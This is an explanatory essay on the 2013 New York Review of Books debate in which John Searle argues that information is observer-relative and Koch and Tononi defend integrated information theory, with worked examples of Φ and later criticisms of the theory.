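# John Searle's 2013 review of Christof Koch and the Koch–Tononi reply on information and consciousness

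## Koch's book, integrated information theory and the 2013 exchange

In early 2013 the philosopher John Searle and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued in *The New York Review of Books* about whether information can explain consciousness. Koch had defended Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), according to which consciousness is identical to a certain kind of integrated cause-and-effect structure in a physical system. Searle objected that information exists only relative to a conscious observer and so cannot explain consciousness. Koch and Tononi replied that IIT uses a different kind of information, which a system has for itself. The exchange was short, and it is hard to follow mostly because of the theory, which has changed somewhat since 2013.

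### The authors and the order of events

Searle held the Slusser chair of philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, according to his contributor's page at The New York Review of Books. He was best known for the "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle held that a computer running a program understands no more than this person does (Semafor, *'Chinese room' philosopher John Searle dies*, 2025). He died on 17 September 2025 (Kuhn, *John Searle (1932-2025)*, 2025).

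According to Hunt (2013), who interviewed him that March, Koch had been a professor at Caltech for 27 years before moving to Seattle as chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science. For much of his career he worked on consciousness with Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Tononi, who developed IIT, was a professor of psychiatry at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

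Koch's *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*, published by MIT Press in 2012, is a short book that is part memoir and part overview of the neuroscience of perception. Harrington (2015) points out in a review titled *Consciousness* that IIT comes in near the end. Searle's review, "Can Information Theory Explain Consciousness?", ran in the issue of 10 January 2013. It was available by 4 January, when a blog post, *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013), quoted and disputed it. Koch and Tononi (2013) replied with a letter, *Can a photodiode be conscious?*, in the issue of 7 March, and the magazine printed Searle's answer directly below it. Despite the letter's title, only Searle's answer discusses a photodiode.

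In May, the ASSC Forum's *Journal Club* (2013), an online reading group for the July meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, announced that Searle, Koch and Tononi would continue the debate in a roundtable at the meeting. Searle cancelled in June, and Gary Marcus of New York University took his place.

### What both sides mean by consciousness

In this dispute, consciousness means experience, not intelligence, self-awareness or the ability to report what one sees. A system is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that system. Searle had explained this in a 2005 review of another of Koch's books for The New York Review of Books. Consciousness, he wrote, consists of states of sentience or feeling that typically begin when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and continue until the person falls asleep again. Dreams are also conscious states. Worrying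 about one's pain is a conscious state beyond the pain itself, and a creature can be conscious without being able to worry in this way.

Koch and Tononi accept all this, along with Searle's further claim that experience is observer-independent, meaning it exists regardless of what anyone thinks about it, as mountains do. Money, by contrast, is observer-relative, since it exists only because people treat it as money. Someone with a toothache has a toothache even if everyone around her takes her for a robot. In their letter to The New York Review of Books, Koch and Tononi call this exactly the starting point of IIT and cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" in support. The two sides therefore mean the same thing by "consciousness" but use the word "information" differently.

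### Searle's 2005 review of Koch

Searle's hostility in 2013 probably did not come from distrust of brain science. In 2005 he reviewed *The Quest for Consciousness*, which Koch wrote in close collaboration with Crick, and called it the best book on consciousness by a neuroscientist that he had seen in recent years. He also named neurobiology as the field most likely to produce lasting results on the subject.

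Koch was then looking for the neuronal correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of neural events sufficient for a given experience. One of his favourite tools was binocular rivalry, in which an experimenter shows horizontal lines to one eye and vertical lines to the other, and the subject typically sees one pattern or the other rather than a grid. The experience switches while the stimuli stay the same, so any neural activity that switches with the experience is a candidate for the correlate. Searle thought these experiments beautiful but doubted that they would answer the main question, which for him was how the brain produces a unified field of experience. Because the subjects are already awake, he argued, the experiments can explain only how a conscious brain comes to have a particular perception. He pointed out that Koch's approach, taken literally, predicts that triggering the correlate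 of red in an otherwise unconscious person would produce a flash of red, after which the person would lapse back into unconsciousness. Searle doubited that brains work this way, but he left the matter to further research and said that philosophical argument could not settle it.

Searle also had more purely philosophical complaints. Koch had written that people never perceive the external world, only representations of it, and that a "nonconscious homunculus" at the front of the brain makes their decisions. Searle thought both ideas were badly wrong but did not damage the scientific work. He counted Koch as an ally on the point he cared about most. Both of them, he said, rejected the view that a mind is a computer program that any sufficiently complex hardware could run.

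These objections do not involve information theory. Koch's turn to it became public over the next few years. His 2009 Scientific American column, *A "Complex" Theory of Consciousness*, presents Tononi's theory as the tool that researchers had lacked for making an old hunch about information and the mind predictive. The introduction is awkward in one respect, because Koch illustrates information with lines on paper and charges in a PC's memory, which hold the same content in different materials. This is information in the everyday sense, something that somebody reads, and anyone who came to IIT through such examples could fairly suppose that the theory was about information of that kind.

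In 2005 Searle complained that Koch had no good account of the unity of experience. Koch then took up integrated information theory, which begins from that unity.

### Shannon information

The standard measure of information comes from the engineer Claude Shannon, who needed to know how much a telephone line or telegraph cable could carry. Shannon information measures, in bits, how much a signal reduces uncertainty. A fair coin toss has two equally likely outcomes, so learning the result gives 1 bit. If a signal can take one of eight equally likely forms, receiving it gives 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify which one it is. In general, with *N* equally likely possibilities, the information is log₂ *N* bits.

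A source carries less information when its outcomes are not equally likely, because they are easier to predict. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten, for example, gives only about 0.47 bits per toss on average.

Shannon's measure of information does not depend on what a signal means. A 3-bit signal carries three bits whether it stands for a musical note, a floor of a building or nothing at all. Koch and Tononi grant in their letter that, in Shannon's theory, the meaning of a signal is up to whoever receives it. Searle's argument against information-based theories starts from this point.

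### Integrated information

IIT starts from two features of experience and tries to specify what a physical system must be like to have them. First, experience is differentiated. Even the seemingly very poor experience of seeing a plain dark screen is what it is partly because it differs from seeing a blue screen, a face or any frame of any film. Second, experience is unified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of a white billiard ball, whose whiteness and roundness a person sees together rather than as separate experiences that are then added up.

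Tononi proposed that the physical basis of experience must share both features. It must have many possible states, and its parts must depend on one another so closely that it can't be described as several independent systems. The encyclopedia notes that Tononi later described this step from experience to physics as an inference to the best explanation. Because the step is not a deduction, a critic can accept both observations about experience without accepting his conclusion about its physical basis.

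Integrated information, written Φ ("phi"), measures how far a system meets the two conditions. It is the information the whole system specifies about its own states beyond what its parts specify separately. In the 2008 version of the theory, one first determines how far the system's present state, together with its mechanism, narrows down what its state was a moment ago. One then divides the system into parts, does the same for each part alone, and measures how much information is lost. Φ is based on the division that loses the least information.

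Two switches are enough to show the calculation. Each can be on or off, so the pair has four possible states. Suppose first that each switch keeps its own setting from one moment to the next. If A is now on and B is off, then A was on and B was off before. The pair's current state therefore specifies one of four possible past states, which is 2 bits of information. Taken separately, A specifies its own past (1 bit), and so does B (1 bit). Together these equal the pair's 2 bits, so Φ is zero.

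Suppose instead that each switch copies the other. If A is now on and B is off, A must have been off before and B on, so the pair again specifies 2 bits. But A's present setting records B's previous one, so taken alone it gives no information about A's own past. The same is true of B. The parts specify 0 bits and the whole specifies 2, so Φ is 2 bits. The pair has four possible states in both cases, so the difference in Φ comes from the wiring.

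### The photodiode and the camera

Tononi had been explaining his theory with two thought experiments since at least *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004). He also used them to introduce it in the 2008 paper that Searle quotes, "Consciousness as Integrated Information: A Provisional Manifesto".

In one thought experiment, a person and a photodiode, a simple light sensor, face a screen that goes on and off. Both respond differently to light and dark, but presumably only the person sees anything. Balduzzi and Tononi's *Qualia* (2009) quantifies the difference. The photodiode's current is either above or below a threshold, so when the screen lights up, the device rules out one of two alternatives, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information. When the person sees light, the brain rules out every other experience the person could have been having, with or without sound.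 Tononi told The New York Times (2010) that "one out of two isn't a lot of information," whereas one out of trillions is.

In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) use a camera to answer the objection that one could simply use more sensors. They imagine a sensor chip of a million photodiodes, each either on or off. The chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so one picture carries a million bits, and the chip would enter a different state for every frame of every film ever made. They write that few would argue it is conscious, where Tononi had written "nobody" in 2004. They explain that the photodiodes do not interact, so the camera would work just as well if the chip were sawn into a million pieces. The million bits exist for a person who looks at the whole photograph, but the chip as a single system integrates none of them. Like the two switches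 that each keep their own setting, it has a Φ of zero.

The photodiode's Φ is not zero, however. If the photodiode is treated as a sensor joined to a detector, the detector's state specifies what the sensor was doing a moment earlier, and separating the two destroys that one bit. The thought experiment starts from the ordinary assumption that a photodiode sees nothing. Tononi could have kept that assumption by requiring a minimum Φ, but in his 2008 manifesto he credits a binary photodiode with "exactly 1 bit of consciousness". By the same reasoning, the camera chip's million photodiodes each have a tiny experience, though the chip as a whole has none. The formulas and the example have since changed. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi give their "minimally conscious" photodiode a feedback loop, in which a second element stores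 the last input and makes the detector more sensitive to the next.

The evidence that defenders of IIT cite comes from brains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways cortical activity can change as consciousness fades. It may break up into local patches, losing integration, or stay widespread but become repetitive, losing differentiation. Both changes fit the theory well. But someone who thinks, as Searle did, that consciousness is a biological product of brains can accept all these findings and conclude that a conscious brain needs integration. The findings do not show that consciousness *is* integrated information, and only that stronger claim has any implications for photodiodes.

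Koch's book makes the stronger claim. Harrington quotes a passage in which Koch calls consciousness an elementary property of "living matter". A dozen pages later, Koch drops the restriction to living things and says that any system whose states of information are both differentiated and integrated feels like something from the inside. Footnotes2Plato's *Neuroscientist Christoph Koch comes out as a panpsychist?* (2012) picked out this passage within months of the book's publication. When Hunt asked why consciousness should be tied to information at all, Koch said he couldn't say, and compared the question to asking why there is something rather than nothing.

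Searle focused on the photodiode example. According to the January blog post, his review had already compared the photodiode to a mercury thermometer, whose mercury "knows nothing about temperature or anything else" and merely expands and contracts in a way that people can use. In March he quoted the manifesto's sentence about 1 bit of consciousness and called it, on its face, a *reductio ad absurdum* of any theory that implies it. He then asked whose information that one bit was.

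## Searle's argument that information depends on an observer

Searle's answer was that the photodiode's bit belongs to the people who know what the device does. He thought the same of all information outside conscious minds. His March letter in The New York Review of Books restates the argument in a few sentences, which come to this:

1. Consciousness is observer-independent.
2. Information exists in only two ways. Either it is part of a conscious thought, such as Searle's thought that Obama is president, or a conscious being attributes it to something that is not conscious, as Searle does with his computer.
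3. Either way, there is no information without a conscious being, so information presupposes consciousness.
4. Therefore information cannot explain consciousness.

A theory that explained consciousness by the information in conscious thoughts would be circular. If it instead used the information people attribute to things, consciousness would depend on those people, and a toothache could come and go as an onlooker's interpretation changed. Premise 1 rules this out. Explaining the onlooker's own consciousness would also require another onlooker. So the conclusion follows if premise 2 covers every kind of information. Since Koch and Tononi accept premise 1, the dispute is about premise 2.

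### Mountains, money and pain

Searle holds that pain is observer-independent even though it is subjective. He explains that this can seem odd because people confuse the distinction between subjective and objective modes of existence with the distinction between observer-relative and observer-independent things. In his article *Consciousness* (2000), written for neuroscientists, Searle says that pains, tickles and itches have a subjective mode of existence because they exist only when a conscious subject experiences them, while mountains and molecules have an objective one because they would exist even if nobody had ever experienced anything.

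In a passage from *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), which New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) reproduces, Searle calls mountains objective because they exist independently of any perceiver or mental state. Money is observer-relative and does not exist independently in this way. Its mode of existence is harder to classify, though, because nobody has to feel money for it to exist.

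Pain is subjective because someone has to feel it, but it is also observer-independent, because that person does not decide to count some neutral state as pain. Money depends on minds in a different way, since something is money only because people treat it as money. Searle objects that information depends on minds in the same way money does.

The blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* objects that the observer-independence of consciousness is far from obvious, because it is so hard to prove that another being is conscious. But a pain can exist even if nobody else can verify it, just as a planet can exist even if no telescope can detect it. Searle also uses "subjective" for claims whose truth depends on attitudes, such as "Bill Clinton is a good president", but not "Bill Clinton weighs 210 pounds". A statement that someone has a pain in her lower back is as objective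 as the one about Clinton's weight, even though the pain itself exists only for her. This is why Searle thinks there can be an objective science of consciousness.

### The thermometer

Searle's review applies the distinction to information using the example of a mercury thermometer. When a room warms up, heat passes into the bulb and the mercury expands. Because it can expand only into a narrow tube, the column rises a visible distance. All of this is as observer-independent as a mountain. Someone then reads 20 degrees on the scale because a manufacturer printed that number there. A manufacturer using Fahrenheit would have printed 68 at the same height.

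Searle holds that the mercury in a thermometer provides information only to someone who reads it. If everyone died, the mercury would keep rising and falling, but nobody would learn the temperature from it. Its height would still match the room's temperature, however, and much of the case against premise 2 rests on that match.

### From computation to information

Searle had first made this kind of argument about computers. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, he asked what sort of fact about a brain could make it a computer.

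Searle started from Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised device that rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape, moving the tape one square at a time, according to a program. A home computer contains voltages rather than 0s and 1s, and engineers have decided which voltage counts as which digit. The philosopher Ned Block had described logic gates made out of cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested that pigeons trained to peck could serve as a Turing machine. Searle pointed out that a carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states to which someone can assign symbols.

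The function a logic gate computes depends on which voltage is assigned to 1 and which to 0, even though the assignment doesn't change the gate's electrical behavior. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high counts as 1, the gate computes AND, since the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high counts as 0, the gate computes OR, since the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

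Searle also claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program. He admitted that a stricter definition of computation, with requirements about how one state causes the next, could probably rule this out. In a 1990 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith also objected that a computer can simulate digestion, but nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate an aeroplane. Neither point refutes Searle's more basic claim that even in a machine well suited to computing, the symbols are there only because someone assigns them. He repeated the argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Thomas Nagel's review of the book, also in The New York Review of Books, quotes its conclusion that people assign computational states to a system rather than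 finding them in its physics.

Searle had conceded more in his Chinese room argument of 1980. There he granted that a machine runs a program, just as the man in the room follows his rulebook, and denied only that the machine understands anything by doing so. In 1990 he withdrew that concession and said that a machine does not literally follow rules at all. Nagel explains the difference between the man and the machine with long division. A clerk who has learned the procedure by rote, without knowing that the marks stand for numbers, at least knows that he is following rules. A machine that does the division doesn't know even that, and only behaves as the laws of physics require.

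If the Chinese room argument works, running a program is not enough for a mind. The later argument is meant to show instead that the claim "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, and so is not even false. Searle said he should have seen this ten years earlier.

Searle had already extended the point to information in his 1990 address. When a car comes towards him, he said, light striking his retina sets off a series of electrochemical reactions that ends in a visual experience. A computer model of vision ends with a sentence such as "There is a car coming toward me", which somebody has to read. He concluded that the brain, in its own operations, does no information processing. His 2013 argument against Koch is much the same, but it targets a theory of consciousness rather than the computer model of the mind.

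"Observer-relative" is a slightly misleading name for what Searle had in mind. Preston points out in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that a machine computes because its designers once assigned 0 and 1 to its states, much as a central bank once gave certain pieces of paper the status of currency. After that, it is an objective fact that the machine is a computer, whether or not anyone is watching it and whatever anyone now thinks. This account is an improvement, since a thermometer in an empty house is still a thermometer. It also makes Searle's argument easier to test, because one can ask whether every kind of information requires someone to have made an assignment.

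### Meaning and correlation

People choose the logic gate's labels, and swapping them turned AND into OR. Whichever labels people choose, the output voltage depends on the inputs in the same way, and an engineer could learn just as much about the inputs by measuring it.

The usual example is tree rings, whose number varies with the tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. In a 1997 reply to David Chalmers in The New York Review of Books, Searle said that the rings are information about the tree's age only to someone capable of interpreting them. But he had not always insisted on this. In *Consciousness and Language*, a review of Searle's 2002 collection of essays, Proust quotes him as accepting a "perfectly reasonable, but a different meaning" of the word "information", in which saying that the rings contain information just means that their number covaries with the tree's age.

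This concession seriously weakens premise 2. If "information" means only something a thinker reads off, the premise is true by definition, and a scientist who means correlation can accept it and continue their work. If the word also covers correlation, the premise is false.

Correlation can also help explain mental representation. Proust describes how the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build a theory of representation from it. On his account, a brain state represents a predator, for example, if it covaries with the presence of a predator, regularly triggers a response such as flight, and has the function of carrying that information. Searle would probably object to the word "function", because he regards functions as observer-relative too. But the state covaries with the predator and triggers flight whether or not anyone assigns it a function or interprets it. Dretske's theory is about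 representation, however, and a state could meet all his conditions without there being anything it feels like to be in it.

Searle argued in his defence in 1997 that without interpreters the notion of information becomes empty, because everything then contains information. This is a different objection, and it is hard to reconcile with premise 2. Everything around us has mass, but mass does not depend on observers. If rocks contain information when nobody is around, then information does not depend on observers either, and the problem is that it is too common to explain why brains are conscious and rocks are not. A theory can address this problem by specifying which information matters, as IIT tries to do by requiring integration.

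I think there is a better defence, which concerns the amount of information.

Someone who reads a thermometer in whole degrees from 0 to 31 distinguishes 32 readings, which gives 5 bits if they are all equally likely. Reading it in half degrees gives 64 possibilities and 6 bits, although the mercury behaves the same way. Brette makes a related point against IIT in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*. A reduction in uncertainty is relative to prior knowledge of the possibilities, and that knowledge belongs to the observer who listed them, not to the photodiode. So even if a correlation exists without an observer, the number of bits may still depend on somebody's choices. Setting meaning aside is therefore not enough to make a measure of information observer-independent. This does not establish premise 2, because a theory might fix the possibilities without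 an observer.

### Floridi's comparison with food

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford, rejected Searle's division of phenomena into relative and absolute. In a letter to The New York Review of Books responding to Searle's 2014 review of his book *The 4th Revolution*, he argued that many phenomena are relational. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance and the organism that will absorb it. This does not make food a matter of opinion, since sand never counts as food. Floridi held that semantic information, such as a train timetable, likewise depends on the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver. He compared insisting that it must be either relative or absolute to insisting that the border between two countries must lie in one of them.

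Searle replied that "information" is systematically ambiguous between the observer-independent information in a conscious mind and the derivative information in books, computers and temperature gauges. He held that both kinds depend on consciousness, which repeats premise 2. He spent most of the reply on Floridi's larger claim that reality is informational, and did not discuss food.

The comparison deserved an answer because food is relative to an organism without being observer-relative in Searle's sense. Grass is food for cows because of how they digest it, not because of anyone's interpretation. If some information is like food, premise 2 fails to account for it. But Floridi's timetable is a poor example of such information, because its receiver is a passenger who can read. Searle could agree that a timetable needs a suitable receiver and add that the receiver has to be conscious. Dretske's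 fleeing animal is a harder case for him because, although the animal may well be conscious, the account of how its brain state leads to flight doesn't require it to be.

### Codes and causes

Searle's argument is strongest against theories that explain consciousness by meaning or code. Suppose someone says that a brain is conscious because its patterns of firing encode facts about the world. Searle can ask who reads the code. If nobody does, there are only electrical and chemical events, and calling them a code explains nothing more. If the reader is a little man inside the head, whom Searle calls a homunculus, then the theory assumes the consciousness it was supposed to explain.

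The argument does not apply to explanations by physical causes, and Searle believed that brain processes cause consciousness. In a 2014 passage that New Savanna quotes, he says that a mechanical computer's changes of electronic state are observer-independent and that only the computation is observer-relative. New Savanna dismisses this as a semantic quibble because it doesn't settle whether circuits of that kind could produce consciousness. That question does remain open, but Searle claimed only that calling what the circuits do "computation" cannot settle it either.

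According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle also accused IIT in his review of abandoning causal explanation by turning to information. That charge is fair only if the theory's "information" is something more than causes. If the word only means how the parts of a system affect one another, it may be poorly chosen, but the argument about observers does not refute the theory. A critic would instead have to argue that such causes are not enough to produce experience.

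## The reply that a system can have information for itself

Koch and Tononi replied, in effect, that "information" does mean causes. In their letter to The New York Review of Books, they accept that consciousness is observer-independent and that Shannon information is not. They say IIT relies instead on integrated information, which consists of "differences that make a difference" to a system from its own perspective. In *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, Moon and Pae (2018) trace the phrase to Gregory Bateson and explain that, in IIT, the "differences" are the states a system might have been in a moment ago, and that they make a difference when they help bring about its current state.

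In IIT, intrinsic information is the difference a system makes to itself, as opposed to what an observer can read from it. If intrinsic information exists, Searle's second premise is false, because this information is neither part of anyone's thought nor attributed by anyone. Koch and Tononi give no example in their letter, so the claim is easier to judge from a calculation.

### Counting a system's own past

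Two switches have 2 bits of integrated information if they copy each other and none if each keeps its own setting. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* calculates such figures by intervention. One sets the pair to each of its four possible states in turn, treating all four as equally likely beforehand, runs it for one step, and checks which of them lead to the present state.

Testing one switch alone means repeating the procedure with random signals in place of the other switch's. A switch that only copies its partner is then equally likely to end up on whether it started on or off, so it contributes nothing by itself.

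The amount of information also depends on the system's state. The 2008 paper describes three units, each of which turns on only if the other two were both on a moment before. If one unit is now on and the others are off, only one of the eight possible starting states could have produced this state, and the system generates 3 bits. If all three are off, four of the eight could have produced this state, and the system generates 1 bit.

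These numbers don't depend on the kind of labelling Searle pointed to in computers. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 would turn the three AND gates into OR gates, but it wouldn't change which states lead to which.

Koch and Tononi's letter calls integrated information "novel" and "non-Shannonian", which overstates how much the formula differed from existing ones. The 2008 measure is relative entropy, a standard quantity in information theory, and the 2008 paper describes it as information in the classic sense of reduced uncertainty. What the formula measured was new. Shannon's theory concerns what a receiver learns about a source, whereas the 2008 measure concerns how far a system's present state narrows down its own possible past states.

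### What "intrinsic" came to mean

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, describe more fully what makes information intrinsic. They measure causes and effects by intervention, as in 2008, but now a system's current state must also affect its next state. They consider only the state the system is in, not an average over many states, and they treat everything outside the system as a fixed background. They also give all possible states equal weight, however often each occurs.

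The equal weighting removes one way for an observer to affect the result. Suppose a light sensor is in a room that is lit 90% of the time. An engineer who knows this gains less than 1 bit from an average reading, and would gain more if the lighting became less predictable. In IIT, the sensor's two states count equally in both cases, because the calculation depends on what the mechanism can do, not on what anyone expects it to do.

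The formula changed too. For a present state *s* and a possible next state *s′*, the intrinsic information is

*p*(*s′* | *s*) × log₂ [*p*(*s′* | *s*) / *p*(*s′*)],

where *p*(*s′* | *s*) is the probability that *s* leads to *s′*, and *p*(*s′*) is the average probability of reaching *s′* from all possible present states. If two switches copy each other reliably, the present state leads to one next state with certainty, against an average of one in four, and the result is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. Now suppose that A still copies B but B has become random. Two next states are possible, each with probability ½, and the result for either is ½ × log₂ 2 = 0.5. Shannon's measure would give 1 bit. The 2022 formula gives less because it penalises a system whose influence is spread over several outcomes, so by then the measure really was non-Shannonian.

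In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) compare the two notions point by point. In one of their examples, a unit X drives two others, A and B. Since A and B vary together, each carries Shannon information about the other. But forcing A on does nothing to B, so neither has any causal power over the other. Tree rings likewise have no causal power over a tree's age, since carving an extra ring into a tree would not make it older. Correlation therefore does not meet IIT's requirement of causal power, though it may be enough to refute Searle's second premise.

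Zaeemzadeh and Tononi agree with Searle that symbols mean nothing without somebody to interpret them. If Alice sees her house on fire and texts Bob, Shannon's theory can describe how efficiently the symbols travel, but not what they mean. In IIT, the meaning lies in the structure of causes and effects that makes up Alice's experience, and in the similar structure that the message sets off in Bob. "Information" may not be a good name for such a structure. In *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, Lopez and Montemayor (2024) complain that the word's meaning seems to have shifted since the theory's first version, and that even the 2022 paper never defines it on its own.

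### "In the eye of the beholder"

In his answer, Searle repeated that a photodiode by itself knows nothing. He wrote that integrated information in protons, personal computers and smartphones is likewise "all in the eye of the beholder".

Searle's answer mostly assumes what is in dispute. He wrote that Koch and Tononi claimed to accept his objection about the photodiode, but they had accepted only that Shannon information is observer-relative. He did not identify any step in the calculation of integrated information that needs an observer. A photodiode knows nothing, but switch A can depend on switch B without knowing anything about it. Searle himself held that a computer's changes of electronic state are observer-independent, and the 2008 measure uses only facts about which states lead to which.

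Searle might have found more support in a later paper by Albantakis and colleagues, who write that something exists physically if it can have causes and effects "as judged by a conscious observer/manipulator". Taken literally, this would make causal power observer-relative. But they assume in the same paper that the world persists independently of anyone's experience, so the sentence is probably about how people find out what causes what.

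Francis Fallon, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on IIT, thinks Searle's answer largely repeats his original claims. In his view, Koch and Tononi gave good reason to think that IIT addresses exactly what worried Searle. He also suggests that Searle might have reason to adopt the theory. Searle had said for years that the brain's special causal powers explain consciousness, and IIT is at least an attempt to specify those powers.

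Searle had left some room for this in his 1997 reply to Chalmers in The New York Review of Books. He said an explanation of consciousness would have to begin with things like synapses, peptides and ion channels, but that scientists might later find more general principles that abstract from the biology. IIT offers such principles, though they may be more abstract than Searle had in mind. For Albantakis and colleagues, all that matters about a neuron is how its states affect the probabilities of other states, and its chemistry has no further role. Searle could more easily have accepted what Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, call "weak" IIT. In this version, researchers look for measures that track consciousness in particular experiments, without claiming that consciousness is identical to integrated information.

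### Who chooses the units?

A critic can accept that the parts of a system affect one another whether or not anyone is watching, and still ask who decided what the parts are. The calculation above assumed two switches, each either on or off, that change in steps. The voltage in a real switch varies continuously, and someone could just as well distinguish four levels as two. Brette objected that bits are relative to a list of possibilities drawn up by an observer. Giving every possibility equal weight doesn't settle which ones should be on the list.

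This is the problem of graining, or how to choose the units, time steps and states used to describe a physical system. For a brain, the units might be single neurons or groups of them, the time steps might last one millisecond or a hundred, and a neuron's state might be whether it fires or how many times it fires.

The choice can determine whether a system as a whole has any integrated information, as an example in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* shows. Suppose that one unit with 256 possible outputs copies another of the same kind. This gives 8 bits of integrated information. But suppose that each unit is really a box of eight on/off elements, and that each element in one box copies only its counterpart in the other. The system is then eight unconnected pairs with 1 bit each, and the whole has none. The paper concludes that the boxes were an artificial choice and that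 one must analyse a system down to its elementary components.

It is unclear where such an analysis would stop. Barrett (2014), in *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*, counts Searle among the critics who had said that IIT's measures fail to capture an intrinsic perspective, and he uses the photodiode to show why. The photodiode has 1 bit of information if its only possible states are on and off. But the electrons in its wire fluctuate among many states, and each setting rules out many other configurations of the electromagnetic field. Described at that level, the photodiode would have a different amount of information. Barrett thinks that information can be intrinsic only to the fundamental entities of physics, which are continuous fields, and that IIT needs a new measure that applies to them.

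According to IIT, the right graining is the one with the most integrated information. Albantakis and colleagues base this on the principle of maximal existence, according to which "what exists is what exists the most". To find this graining, one would calculate a brain's integrated information for molecules, neurons and groups of neurons, over every possible time step. If this works, it answers the objection, because observers don't decide which graining has the highest value any more than they decide which mountain is the tallest.

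However, the theory also needs restrictions on what counts as a unit. With the 2008 measure, the rule would select the artificial description of the two boxes, because 8 bits is more than 1. Moon and Pae also suggest that a large part of the cortex and a few neurons in the visual area might tie for the highest value, in which case the rule would not determine which of them was conscious.

Barrett and colleagues go further and argue that Φ is not well-defined for real physical systems. IIT's formulas require that a system's present state alone fix the probabilities of its next state. Many descriptions of physical systems don't meet this condition, because what happens next also depends on what happened before. For example, suppose a swinging pendulum is described only as being "left", "middle" or "right". From the middle, it moves to the side opposite the one it came from. Setting it to "middle"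 therefore doesn't fix the probabilities of what follows, so the calculation cannot start. Adding the pendulum's direction to the description would solve the problem, but IIT has to compare all grainings to find the highest value, including those that leave the direction out.

Excluding every graining of this kind would rule out the ones scientists typically use to model brain dynamics, since Barrett and colleagues point out that brain dynamics have memory under those grainings. They also discuss giving equal weight to all possible past histories, and report that the results do not always settle on a stable value as the histories get longer. Continuous quantities such as a neuron's voltage cause a separate problem, because their values cannot all be weighted equally unless they have definite limits.

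According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. Experimenters use proxies instead. For the most successful one, they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as IIT predicts, but this result is also compatible with weak IIT and arguably with rival theories.

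None of this proves Searle right, since a quantity can be undefined without being observer-relative. But Koch and Tononi's letter called IIT "mathematically precise", and it isn't precise for brains. Until someone repairs the formulas, a researcher who wants a number has to choose the units and time steps, a choice that IIT was supposed to take away from observers.

### Why should it be felt?

Searle ended his answer in The New York Review of Books with what he called the deepest objection, which doesn't depend on observers. He asked why a system that has integrated information should also have experiences, even if Koch and Tononi could define that information in terms of "brute physics". He saw no reason and said that the theory did not seem to be a serious scientific proposal. In 2025, a group of researchers publishing as "IIT-Concerned" also disputed the theory's scientific standing in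 *Nature Neuroscience*, and Tononi and colleagues defended it there. Barrett and colleagues, who cite both papers, mention panpsychism among the group's complaints.

Defenders of IIT say that Searle's question wrongly starts from matter. The theory starts from experience and its properties, and does not try to derive experience from matter. Albantakis and colleagues propose that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects, rather than something that accompanies the structure or results from it. On this view, asking why the structure should also be felt is like asking why H₂O should also be water.

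People accept that water is H₂O because chemistry explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. IIT has at least the beginnings of a comparable explanation. Barrett and colleagues describe work on networks of units connected in a grid, where neighbouring groups of units overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out in the visual field. In the theory, this overlap explains why visual experience feels spread out in space. The result is interesting, but it assumes that the grid's structure is felt and explains only why it would feel spatial.

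The argument for the identity has a gap at the same place. Albantakis and colleagues hold that their physical conditions are sufficient for consciousness because no other property is essential to experience. But even if every experience is unified and specific, it doesn't follow that everything unified and specific in the corresponding physical sense is an experience. Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (XI) Why large language models are not conscious*, accepts that a subject's parts must interact, which is why his finger and two coins in a Roman fountain don't form a subject together. He rejects IIT because it treats a necessary condition as sufficient.

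Much the same question could be asked about Searle's own view. In 1997 Chalmers wrote in The New York Review of Books that "the brain causes consciousness" merely states the problem, and asked why the brain does so and which of its properties are responsible. Stevan Harnad raised the question again in the same magazine in 2005. He imagined that scientists had found the brain activity that causes anxiety, and that someone explained it as a signal to be careful. Harnad asked why the signal has to be felt and not merely transmitted.

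Searle replied that such questions have to stop somewhere. He did not see what more Harnad could want if scientists knew exactly which neural events were necessary and sufficient for which feelings, and could state this in precise laws. Even with a complete physics, people could still ask why its laws hold and not others.

Koch and Tononi could say the same about the identity between experience and integrated information. But Searle was imagining laws so well established that doctors used them every day to relieve pain and mental illness, whereas IIT's proposed law does not yet give a value for a single brain.

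## Which things would be conscious, from photodiodes to computers

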